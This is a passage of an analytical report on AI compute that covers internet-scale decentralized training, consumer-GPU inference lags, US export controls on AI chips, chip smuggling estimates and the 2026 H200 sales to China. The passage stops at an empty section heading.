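In the simplest method, every participant holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and then shares the resulting adjustments with everyone else. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model with 671 billion parameters. Sharing one set of adjustments over a 60-megabit connection would take about eight days. Training requires about 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last 5,000 years.

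Developers have found several ways to send less data:

- Participants can train alone for longer between exchanges. A method called DiLoCo allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.
- They can compress what they send, by rounding the adjustments or leaving out the smallest ones.
- They can divide the model, so that each computer holds only a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This also gets around the small memory of a gaming card.

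However, going from one participant to eight with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a run in a data centre to reach the same quality.

Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, is the best example of what consumer graphics cards can do. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 computers, mostly with consumer cards, trained the model in 40 days. Anyone could join or leave during the run. Despite slow connections, the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place.

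But the network was tiny. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so its 170,000 tokens a second required about 9,000 trillion useful operations a second. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured in 2024, 16 to 26 H100s, or two to four ordinary servers, could have done the same work.

The largest runs have used data-centre hardware. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet links, compressing their updates to the model more than 146-fold. Each participant contributed eight B200s, and the chips alone were worth about $300,000. The run shows that a fairly large model can be trained over slow links, but it used no gaming cards.

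The table compares four runs. The total operations are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The MMLU scores come from a model page on Hugging Face.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Total operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 33% |
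| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | not listed |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67% |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience 40B the largest distributed run of its kind at the time, but the model did no better than guessing on this test. Covenant-72B scored 66%, slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests listed. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

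0G Labs (2026) disputes the claim that Covenant-72B was the largest such run. The company says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. Parameter counts alone don't show which run used more computing, because that also depends on how much data each model was trained on. When 0G Labs made its claim in March 2026, it had started but not finished a public retraining that outsiders could check.

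### How far internet training could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

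Epoch AI doubts that it will, mainly because of the amount of hardware required. The largest active network, Templar, achieved about 1/300 of the useful processing power of a leading data centre. Epoch AI does expect engineers to overcome the slow connections. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to save bandwidth, and combining more of them should allow runs at least 64 times larger.

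Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much hardware volunteers might provide. Folding@home, in which people donated computing time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 million trillion operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Internet networks could therefore grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

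Bitcoin is a weaker comparison than Folding@home because miners do independent calculations and hardly need to communicate, and most now use specialised machines in large facilities. Someone with $30 billion to spend on AI hardware would do better to build a data centre. Folding@home is closer to a network of gaming cards, and internet training at the scale of its peak would be several years behind the largest runs.

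Growth may already have slowed. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and Covenant-72B, which was described in March 2026, was eight times as large. That implies growth of about 4.7 times a year, about as fast as the largest conventional runs grow, so the gap would stay the same. Two runs can't establish a trend, but they don't support a continued rate of 20 times a year.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than initial training. In this later stage, the model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the work is inference, and computers can generate attempts separately using a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 computers contributed this way to INTELLECT-2, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model. Its developer, Prime Intellect, nevertheless trained the larger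 INTELLECT-3 in one place.

### Running models on consumer cards

Inference needs only one card if the whole model fits on it. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models overall. It fitted a trend to each group's scores on four measures and calculated the average distance between the two trends.

| Measure | Average lag of models on one card |
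|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

Anyone with an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could therefore run a model about as good on these measures as the best in the world six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, which fits this warning.

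The estimate is more than a year old. As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, included nothing newer on consumer cards. The list has estimates for open models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that these lagged closed models by an average of four months on its general capability index, up from about three months in October 2025. In October 2026, it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

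Models that fit on one card can't be ahead of the best open models of any size, so they lag by at least four months on the general index, and probably by much more. In *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a developer who favours running models at home forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model from China, in about 18 months. GLM 5.2 was already behind the best closed models, so even his optimistic forecast implies a lag of more than 18 months for that level of ability.

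The lag measures how good one card's answers are, but a card can match an older model's answers while serving far fewer people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new capabilities become widely available within a year, which makes them harder to regulate. This is true for someone who needs a single copy of a model, but much less so for someone who needs thousands of agents working at once, because running that many depends on total compute.

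People can also pool cards to run larger models, but slowly. BigScience's *Petals* spreads a model across volunteers' computers, each holding some of its layers. Every token has to pass through all the layers in turn, and the delays add up. Petals produces up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. That is fast enough for one conversation, but an agent that had to write a million tokens would need almost two days.

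### Who gains most

Buyers with little money but spare electricity gain the most from gaming cards. With $1 million, a university could buy either 500 RTX 5090s at their launch price (about 210 H100e) or 27 B200s (about 68 H100e). The gaming cards would draw nearly nine times as much power and need many more servers. They would suit hundreds of small experiments by separate researchers but would be a poor choice for training one large model.

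Buyers who can't obtain new chips gain most from used ones, and the potential supply is about to grow quickly. Chips more than three years old provided about 0.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Counting all the chips makers had sold by three years earlier, the total will be about 1.7 million at the end of 2026, 7 million at the end of 2027 and 20 million at the end of 2028, minus chips that fail. Halting new production would not change these figures, because the chips already exist.

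Most owners will keep their chips as long as rents stay high, and export controls cover used chips too. But a buyer who obtained even a tenth of the 20 million would have about 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The leading developers would have far more by then, so the buyer would still be several years behind them.

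## How export controls change who gets compute

Export controls mostly change who owns AI chips. They have little effect on the world's total compute as long as other buyers are waiting for the chips that barred buyers can't get. The total falls if chips go unsold, or if makers use scarce parts to build weaker chips that the rules allow. Barred buyers lose much more than the world as a whole, and their loss grows each year as they miss new chip generations.

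The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets the most important export controls. It decides which chips need a licence and for which buyers. Its rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

### How a rule selects chips

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the result is almost the same. If a chip's number formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

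The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia was able to sell the A800 and H800 in China by slowing their links to other chips, without reducing their processing speed.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed, both directions (GB/s) | Status for Chinese buyers |
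|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Without this measure, a maker could have split a large chip into several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. Data-centre chips needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92. A second tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2.

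Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both tiers, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its peak arithmetic speed is only 15% of the H100's, but its memory is larger and about 20% faster, because the rule didn't limit memory. This made the H20 poor for training but fairly good for inference. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed.

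Chinese companies had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100e, compared with roughly $15,000 for someone who could buy a B200. Even when the rules let Chinese buyers spend as much as they liked, they got less than a fifth as much peak processing power per dollar as B200 buyers did.

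### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The controls have tightened overall, though the United States has reversed some of them.

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS replaced the link test and extended the rules to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.
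- 2 December 2024: A new control covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately from processors. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, describes the package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
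- April 2025: The United States began requiring licences for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports itself.
- December 2025: The Trump administration decided to allow some sales of the more powerful H200, and the detailed rule followed in January 2026.

### The law since November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) extended export controls from companies that buy chips to companies that rent them. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

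The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a new rule that requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Exporters already needed a licence for about 40 other countries, and for any company with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. American companies operating in the five added countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

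The rule on renting applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that this threshold equals about 750 H100s, which matches the calculation above (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758). The threshold also equals about 330 B200s.

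Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. It also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, are exempt.

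The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. But BIS now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*.

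Congress could settle the question by extending export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in November WilmerHale still described it as proposed.

Three other bills are closer to becoming law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

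- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking that they are still in their owner's inventory.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

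Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Eastland reports that the company has since announced it will require some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software.

### What happens to 100,000 refused chips

Suppose a rule stops Chinese companies from buying 100,000 B200s, which cost about $3.7 billion and provide 250,000 H100e, in a year when the maker had planned to produce a million chips. The rule's effect depends on whether anyone else wants those 100,000 chips.

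| | Other buyers are waiting | No other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Barred buyers' compute | −250,000 H100e | −250,000 H100e |
| Other buyers' compute | +250,000 H100e | no change |
| World total | no change | −250,000 H100e |
| Maker's revenue | little change | −$3.7 billion |

The second case is an extreme. AI chips sell for several times what they cost to make, so a maker with unsold chips would rather cut its price than its output. If it sold 60,000 of the chips at a lower price, the world would lose 100,000 H100e instead of 250,000.

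The chip market has been much closer to the first case since 2023. If export controls had blocked the sale of a B200 during the 2026 shortage, another customer would almost certainly have bought it within weeks.

Chips that only the barred buyer wants are an exception. When the United States restricted exports of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold chips and on parts it had already ordered. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which recovered only part of the value.

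The weaker chips also use up parts that could have gone into stronger ones. Nvidia makes the H20 from the same processor die as the H100, with much of it switched off. A batch of 100,000 H20s provides about 15,000 H100e, while the same dies could provide up to 100,000 H100e if used in H100s. China imported about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 220,000 H100e, so using the dies this way may have reduced the world's supply of compute by as much as 1.25 million H100e. That is about 6% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The actual loss was smaller, because some H20s probably used dies with too many faults to become H100s, and the H20's memory was no worse than the H100's. A total ban would have avoided this loss by leaving the dies for other customers.

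CSIS's *Export Controls* disputes that withholding chips from one buyer always helps others. It argues that blocking H200 sales to China would not give American companies more of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips, because the two need different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. This is a good point about the short term, since TSMC can't quickly convert one production line into another. But American companies also rent H200s, and in September 2026 they were paying more per hour for them than for H100s. CSIS also notes that Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for its newer chips, which suggests that they and the H200 compete for some of the same resources.

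Lost sales could also leave a chipmaker with less money for research. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, makes this argument by comparing chips to satellites. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He argues that under chip controls, American companies will lose foreign sales in the same way.

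Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips in the China region are currently small. They brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. At that rate they would bring in $9.6 billion a year, or about 5% of what buyers worldwide spent on AI chips in 2025. Nvidia spends roughly a tenth of its revenue on research, so losing all of these sales might cut its research budget by about $1 billion a year.

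Of these losses, only reduced research could lower the growth rate of the world's total compute. If yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 49% to 48% as a result, additions to the total would be about 3% smaller after five years. This effect is doubtful while demand exceeds supply, because the chipmaker earns nearly the same revenue from other customers. It would be much more serious in a slump, when sales to foreign buyers might determine whether a new design recovered its development cost.

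### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that the United States had about 75% of the processing power in its dataset and China about 15%. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose machines that contain restricted chips.

The result could be far off if the study covered a larger share of the machines in some countries than in others. China's true share would be about 26% if the study covered 10% of China's capacity and 20% of the rest of the world's, and 8% if those two percentages were reversed.

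Chip counts give a more complete estimate. *Diversion and resale* implies that China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000. The total, almost 1.9 million, is about 9% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide. China's share would be 7% at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 14% at the high end.

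Both figures suggest that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. They don't show that China's share fell from 15% to 9% during 2025, because one comes from a sample of known supercomputers and the other from estimates of chip sales.

The controls are probably a large part of the reason, but it's hard to say how large. Nvidia said in late 2023 that sales to China and other countries affected by the rules had made up 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had kept buying that share of the world's AI compute, it would have had 4 to 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than twice its estimated total. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because American companies increased their spending very fast in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even without the controls.

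### How many chips get around the rules

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and gives about 700,000.

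The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes these cover about a quarter of the real total, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the one-quarter figure partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute, and both remain unproven in court. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of arranging to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the servers reached China, though the indictment explicitly states this for only $510 million worth.

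The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The company imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the remaining chips as possibly smuggled, but allows that none may have been.

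Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower.

| Period | Earlier median estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI's median estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of the newer and more powerful chips.

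Trade records can be used as a separate check on the smuggling estimate. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate.

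Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. A server built in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore can therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia, but in Malaysia's records as an export to Singapore. Malaysia builds many servers, and TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new plant there could ship up to 5,000 server racks a month. The two countries may also classify the same equipment differently, and some of the servers may contain no restricted chips.

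Import values include freight and insurance, but these add only a few percent, so they can't explain a sixfold difference. The gap is good evidence that many servers reached China without appearing in Malaysia's records as exports to China. It is much weaker evidence of how many AI chips the servers contained.

Smuggling doesn't add to the world's compute, since the chips would have run somewhere else, but it adds substantially to China's. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about 3% of the world total and roughly a third of China's.

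### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In early 2026 IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described this kind of remote access as the easiest option for buyers who can't import advanced chips. A customer can do almost anything with a rented chip that it could do with its own, and until November 2026 most lawyers thought these rentals were legal. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

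Import figures don't show how many of those chips Chinese companies use, because American cloud companies have also built data centres in the region. Nvidia counted 86,000 chips at the sites of one large provider, Megaspeed. If these were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would provide about 190,000 H100e. Renting all of them to Chinese companies would add about 10% to the compute China has at home.

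The new limit of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, is low enough to rule out most large training runs. That many H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about two years for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's. The limit restricts inference less, because a company can divide inference among unconnected sites. On a plain reading of the rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate data centres without any of them needing a licence.

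The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to police, because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

Rented compute is also easier for the United States to cut off. A smuggled chip keeps working until it fails or its owner replaces it, while a cloud company that loses its licence, or fears losing future chip supplies, can end a customer's access in a day. If the new rule holds, Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute in 2027, and other customers would rent the chips instead.

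### Why the effect grows over time

Buyers often order early when they expect a new rule. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware linked the surge to buying before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, though some of the machines were probably for Malaysia's own new data centres.

Chips bought before a ban can stay useful for years. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after exporting H800s to China began to require a licence.

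A simple calculation shows how quickly this advantage fades. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of compute, and the amount each adds grows about 2.5-fold a year, 1.7-fold from higher spending and the rest from better chips. Then an export control stops one of them from buying more chips. The table shows that country's compute as a share of the other's, ignoring chip retirements.

| Years after the control | No new chips | No new chips, but a stockpile | Only the old generation |
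|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 59% |
| 3 | 6% | 11% | 42% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 20% |

The stockpile equals half of what the barred country would have bought in the first year. It nearly doubles that country's compute but delays its decline relative to the other country by only about seven months.

In the last column, the barred country can buy as many old chips as it can afford, but the processing power it gets for its money doesn't increase from year to year. It has 80% as much compute as its rival after one year and only a fifth as much after five, so the control might appear to have failed if it were judged after the first year.

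China's actual position is between these cases and changes with each new rule. It makes some chips, smuggles in others and has sometimes been able to import weaker Nvidia chips legally. Its companies can also keep old chips running for longer. But none of these sources will let China keep pace unless that source also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but part of that growth came from the temporary ban on the H20, and the authorities have since broken up several of the largest known smuggling operations.

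## Selling previous-generation chips to China

Letting a rival country buy an older chip gives it a one-time increase in compute that depends on how many of those chips it gets. The growth rate of its compute rises only if the seller keeps allowing sales of newer designs. In January 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, and analysts calculated that China could buy up to about a million of them. By November Nvidia had probably sold about a tenth of that number and had stopped shipping them, and the Chinese government was keeping most of the available chips out of the mainland.

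### From the H20 to the H200

The United States first allowed China a much weaker chip, the H20. In 2025 the government took 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Nvidia also designed the B30A, a Blackwell chip for Chinese buyers, but President Trump declined to allow it. On 8 December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 instead, for a 25% fee (JD Supra). The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), and 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

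The detailed rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a review of each application, on several conditions:

- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800.
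- Exports of each chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale.
- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

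The testing condition also helps the government collect its fee. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips that must go to an American laboratory for testing become imports. The government can then charge a 25% import tariff, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains. The tariff on a $27,000 chip would be $6,750.

The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow ranges of processing power and memory speed, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 falls in one range and AMD's MI325X in the other. The H100 has the same processing power as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside both ranges. Chips for US data centres are exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

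### How many chips the cap allowed

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales of each chip, so outsiders can only estimate the cap. CNAS started from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025. It assumed that 2 million were H200s and that 85% of those, or 1.7 million, went to US customers. The cap is half of that, or 850,000, and AMD's chip raises it to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) assumed a US share of 75% and calculated a cap of about 790,000 H200s, with a ceiling of about a million for both chips together.

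An H200 counts as one H100e, so the cap would have allowed China to buy about 4% as much compute as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the same chips will be less than 1% of it two years later.

The cap will hardly grow, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. Sales to China would become a lasting source of growth only if the United States applied the same formula to each new generation. Suppose China could buy half as many of each chip as US customers bought two years earlier. If US purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, China's purchases would equal 8% of US purchases (0.5 ÷ 2.5²) and grow just as fast. CNAS warns that chipmakers will use the H200 decision to press for sales of more advanced chips. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block those sales for at least 18 months.

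### The case against the sales

Opponents argue that compute is the main advantage American developers have over Chinese ones, and that selling H200s to China would quickly erode it. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they assume different numbers of chips and levels of Chinese production.

| Estimate | Chips exported | Reported effect | Implied Chinese baseline (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
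| IAPS | 890,000 | Over 250% more processing power | under 356,000 |
| CNAS | 890,000 | Over twice China's 2026 output | 390,000 |
| IFP | up to 1 million | About four times China's 2026 output | 250,000 |
| CFR | 3 million | More than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 | – |

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the 250% as an increase in China's total processing power over its projected 2026 baseline. This baseline can't be all the compute in China, which already had almost 1.9 million H100e by the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. It seems to be one year's new supply. 890,000 H200s would have increased China's total compute at the end of 2025 by about 47%, which is still a large gain from one policy decision.

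The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published its scenario in December 2025, before the cap existed. The scenario's 3 million H200s are more than three times the cap, and more than the 2 million that CNAS thinks Nvidia had sold worldwide. At the cap, the lead over Chinese production would have been much shorter. In CFR's high scenario for Huawei, the company makes a million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, each with about 80% of an H200's processing power, and a million chips of a newer design. Together they would exceed the cap's 890,000 H100e that same year.

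Fewer chips would also mean smaller data centres. CFR calculated that four Chinese companies could each receive 750,000 H200s and build a site almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. If the four companies instead split 890,000 chips equally, each would get about 220,000, enough for a site somewhat less powerful than Colossus.

IAPS also calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much compute. Much of that went to research and to larger models, but a gap this large suggests that the calculation assumes very light use or an efficiency that real services don't reach.

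Opponents also doubt that anyone can control what happens to the chips after delivery. CNAS notes that chips can move from one Chinese company to another, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's armed forces. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation that found no sign of activity at the listed address of one buyer approved under the licensing system. This is evidence of weak checks, but it doesn't show that any chips reached a military user.

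### Whether H200s displace better chips

IFP argues that making H200s for China takes more compute from American customers than it gives China, because H200s and the newer B200s need the same scarce memory. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers can't produce more, making 100,000 H200s uses 600,000 stacks that could have gone into 75,000 B200s.

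By IFP's figures, a B200 has about 2.27 times the processing power of an H200, so the 75,000 lost B200s would have provided 1.7 times as much as the 100,000 H200s. China gains 100,000 H100e and other buyers lose about 170,000. Most of the effect is therefore a transfer to China, but there is also a one-time loss of about 70,000 H100e from the world total. Epoch AI rates the B200 slightly higher, which raises the ratio from 1.7 to about 1.9.

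IFP calls its figures the maximum possible trade-off because it assumes that memory supply can't expand at all. The table shows what happens if memory makers can produce some of the 600,000 stacks on top of what they already planned.

| Share of the memory that is extra output | B200s lost | Other buyers' loss (H100e) | China's gain (H100e) | Change in world total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 170,000 | 100,000 | −70,000 |
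| 41% | 44,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 70% | 22,500 | 51,000 | 100,000 | +49,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | +100,000 |

If at least 41% of the memory is extra output, the sales no longer reduce the world's compute, but American buyers still lose some unless all the memory is extra. The other inputs must also be available, since a chipmaker can't use spare memory without wafers and packaging.

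The real situation in 2026 was probably near the top of the table. All three memory makers had sold all their output for the year. Samsung planned to add nearly 50% to its capacity, but it has only about a fifth of the market and intended most of the increase for a newer type of memory. SK Hynix and Micron don't expect mass production at their new factories before 2027. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its Rubin chips, which is good evidence that the two compete for capacity.

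Refusing to export chips that Nvidia has already made doesn't free any memory for newer ones. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 in early 2026. Only those 250,000 could have displaced B200s, and they could have displaced about 190,000. The world would lose a net 175,000 or so H100e of computing power, roughly 0.5% of the 33 million H100e that chipmakers would add in 2026 if additions grew 2.5-fold.

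Exporting the older stock could still have left American customers with less compute if they wanted to buy it, but IFP found only weak evidence that they did. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025, while Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on US online markets. The evidence grew stronger during 2026 as rents rose. At September's rent of $4.56 an hour, a fully rented H200 bought for $27,000 would have earned back its price in about eight months, excluding server and running costs.

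### The case for the sales

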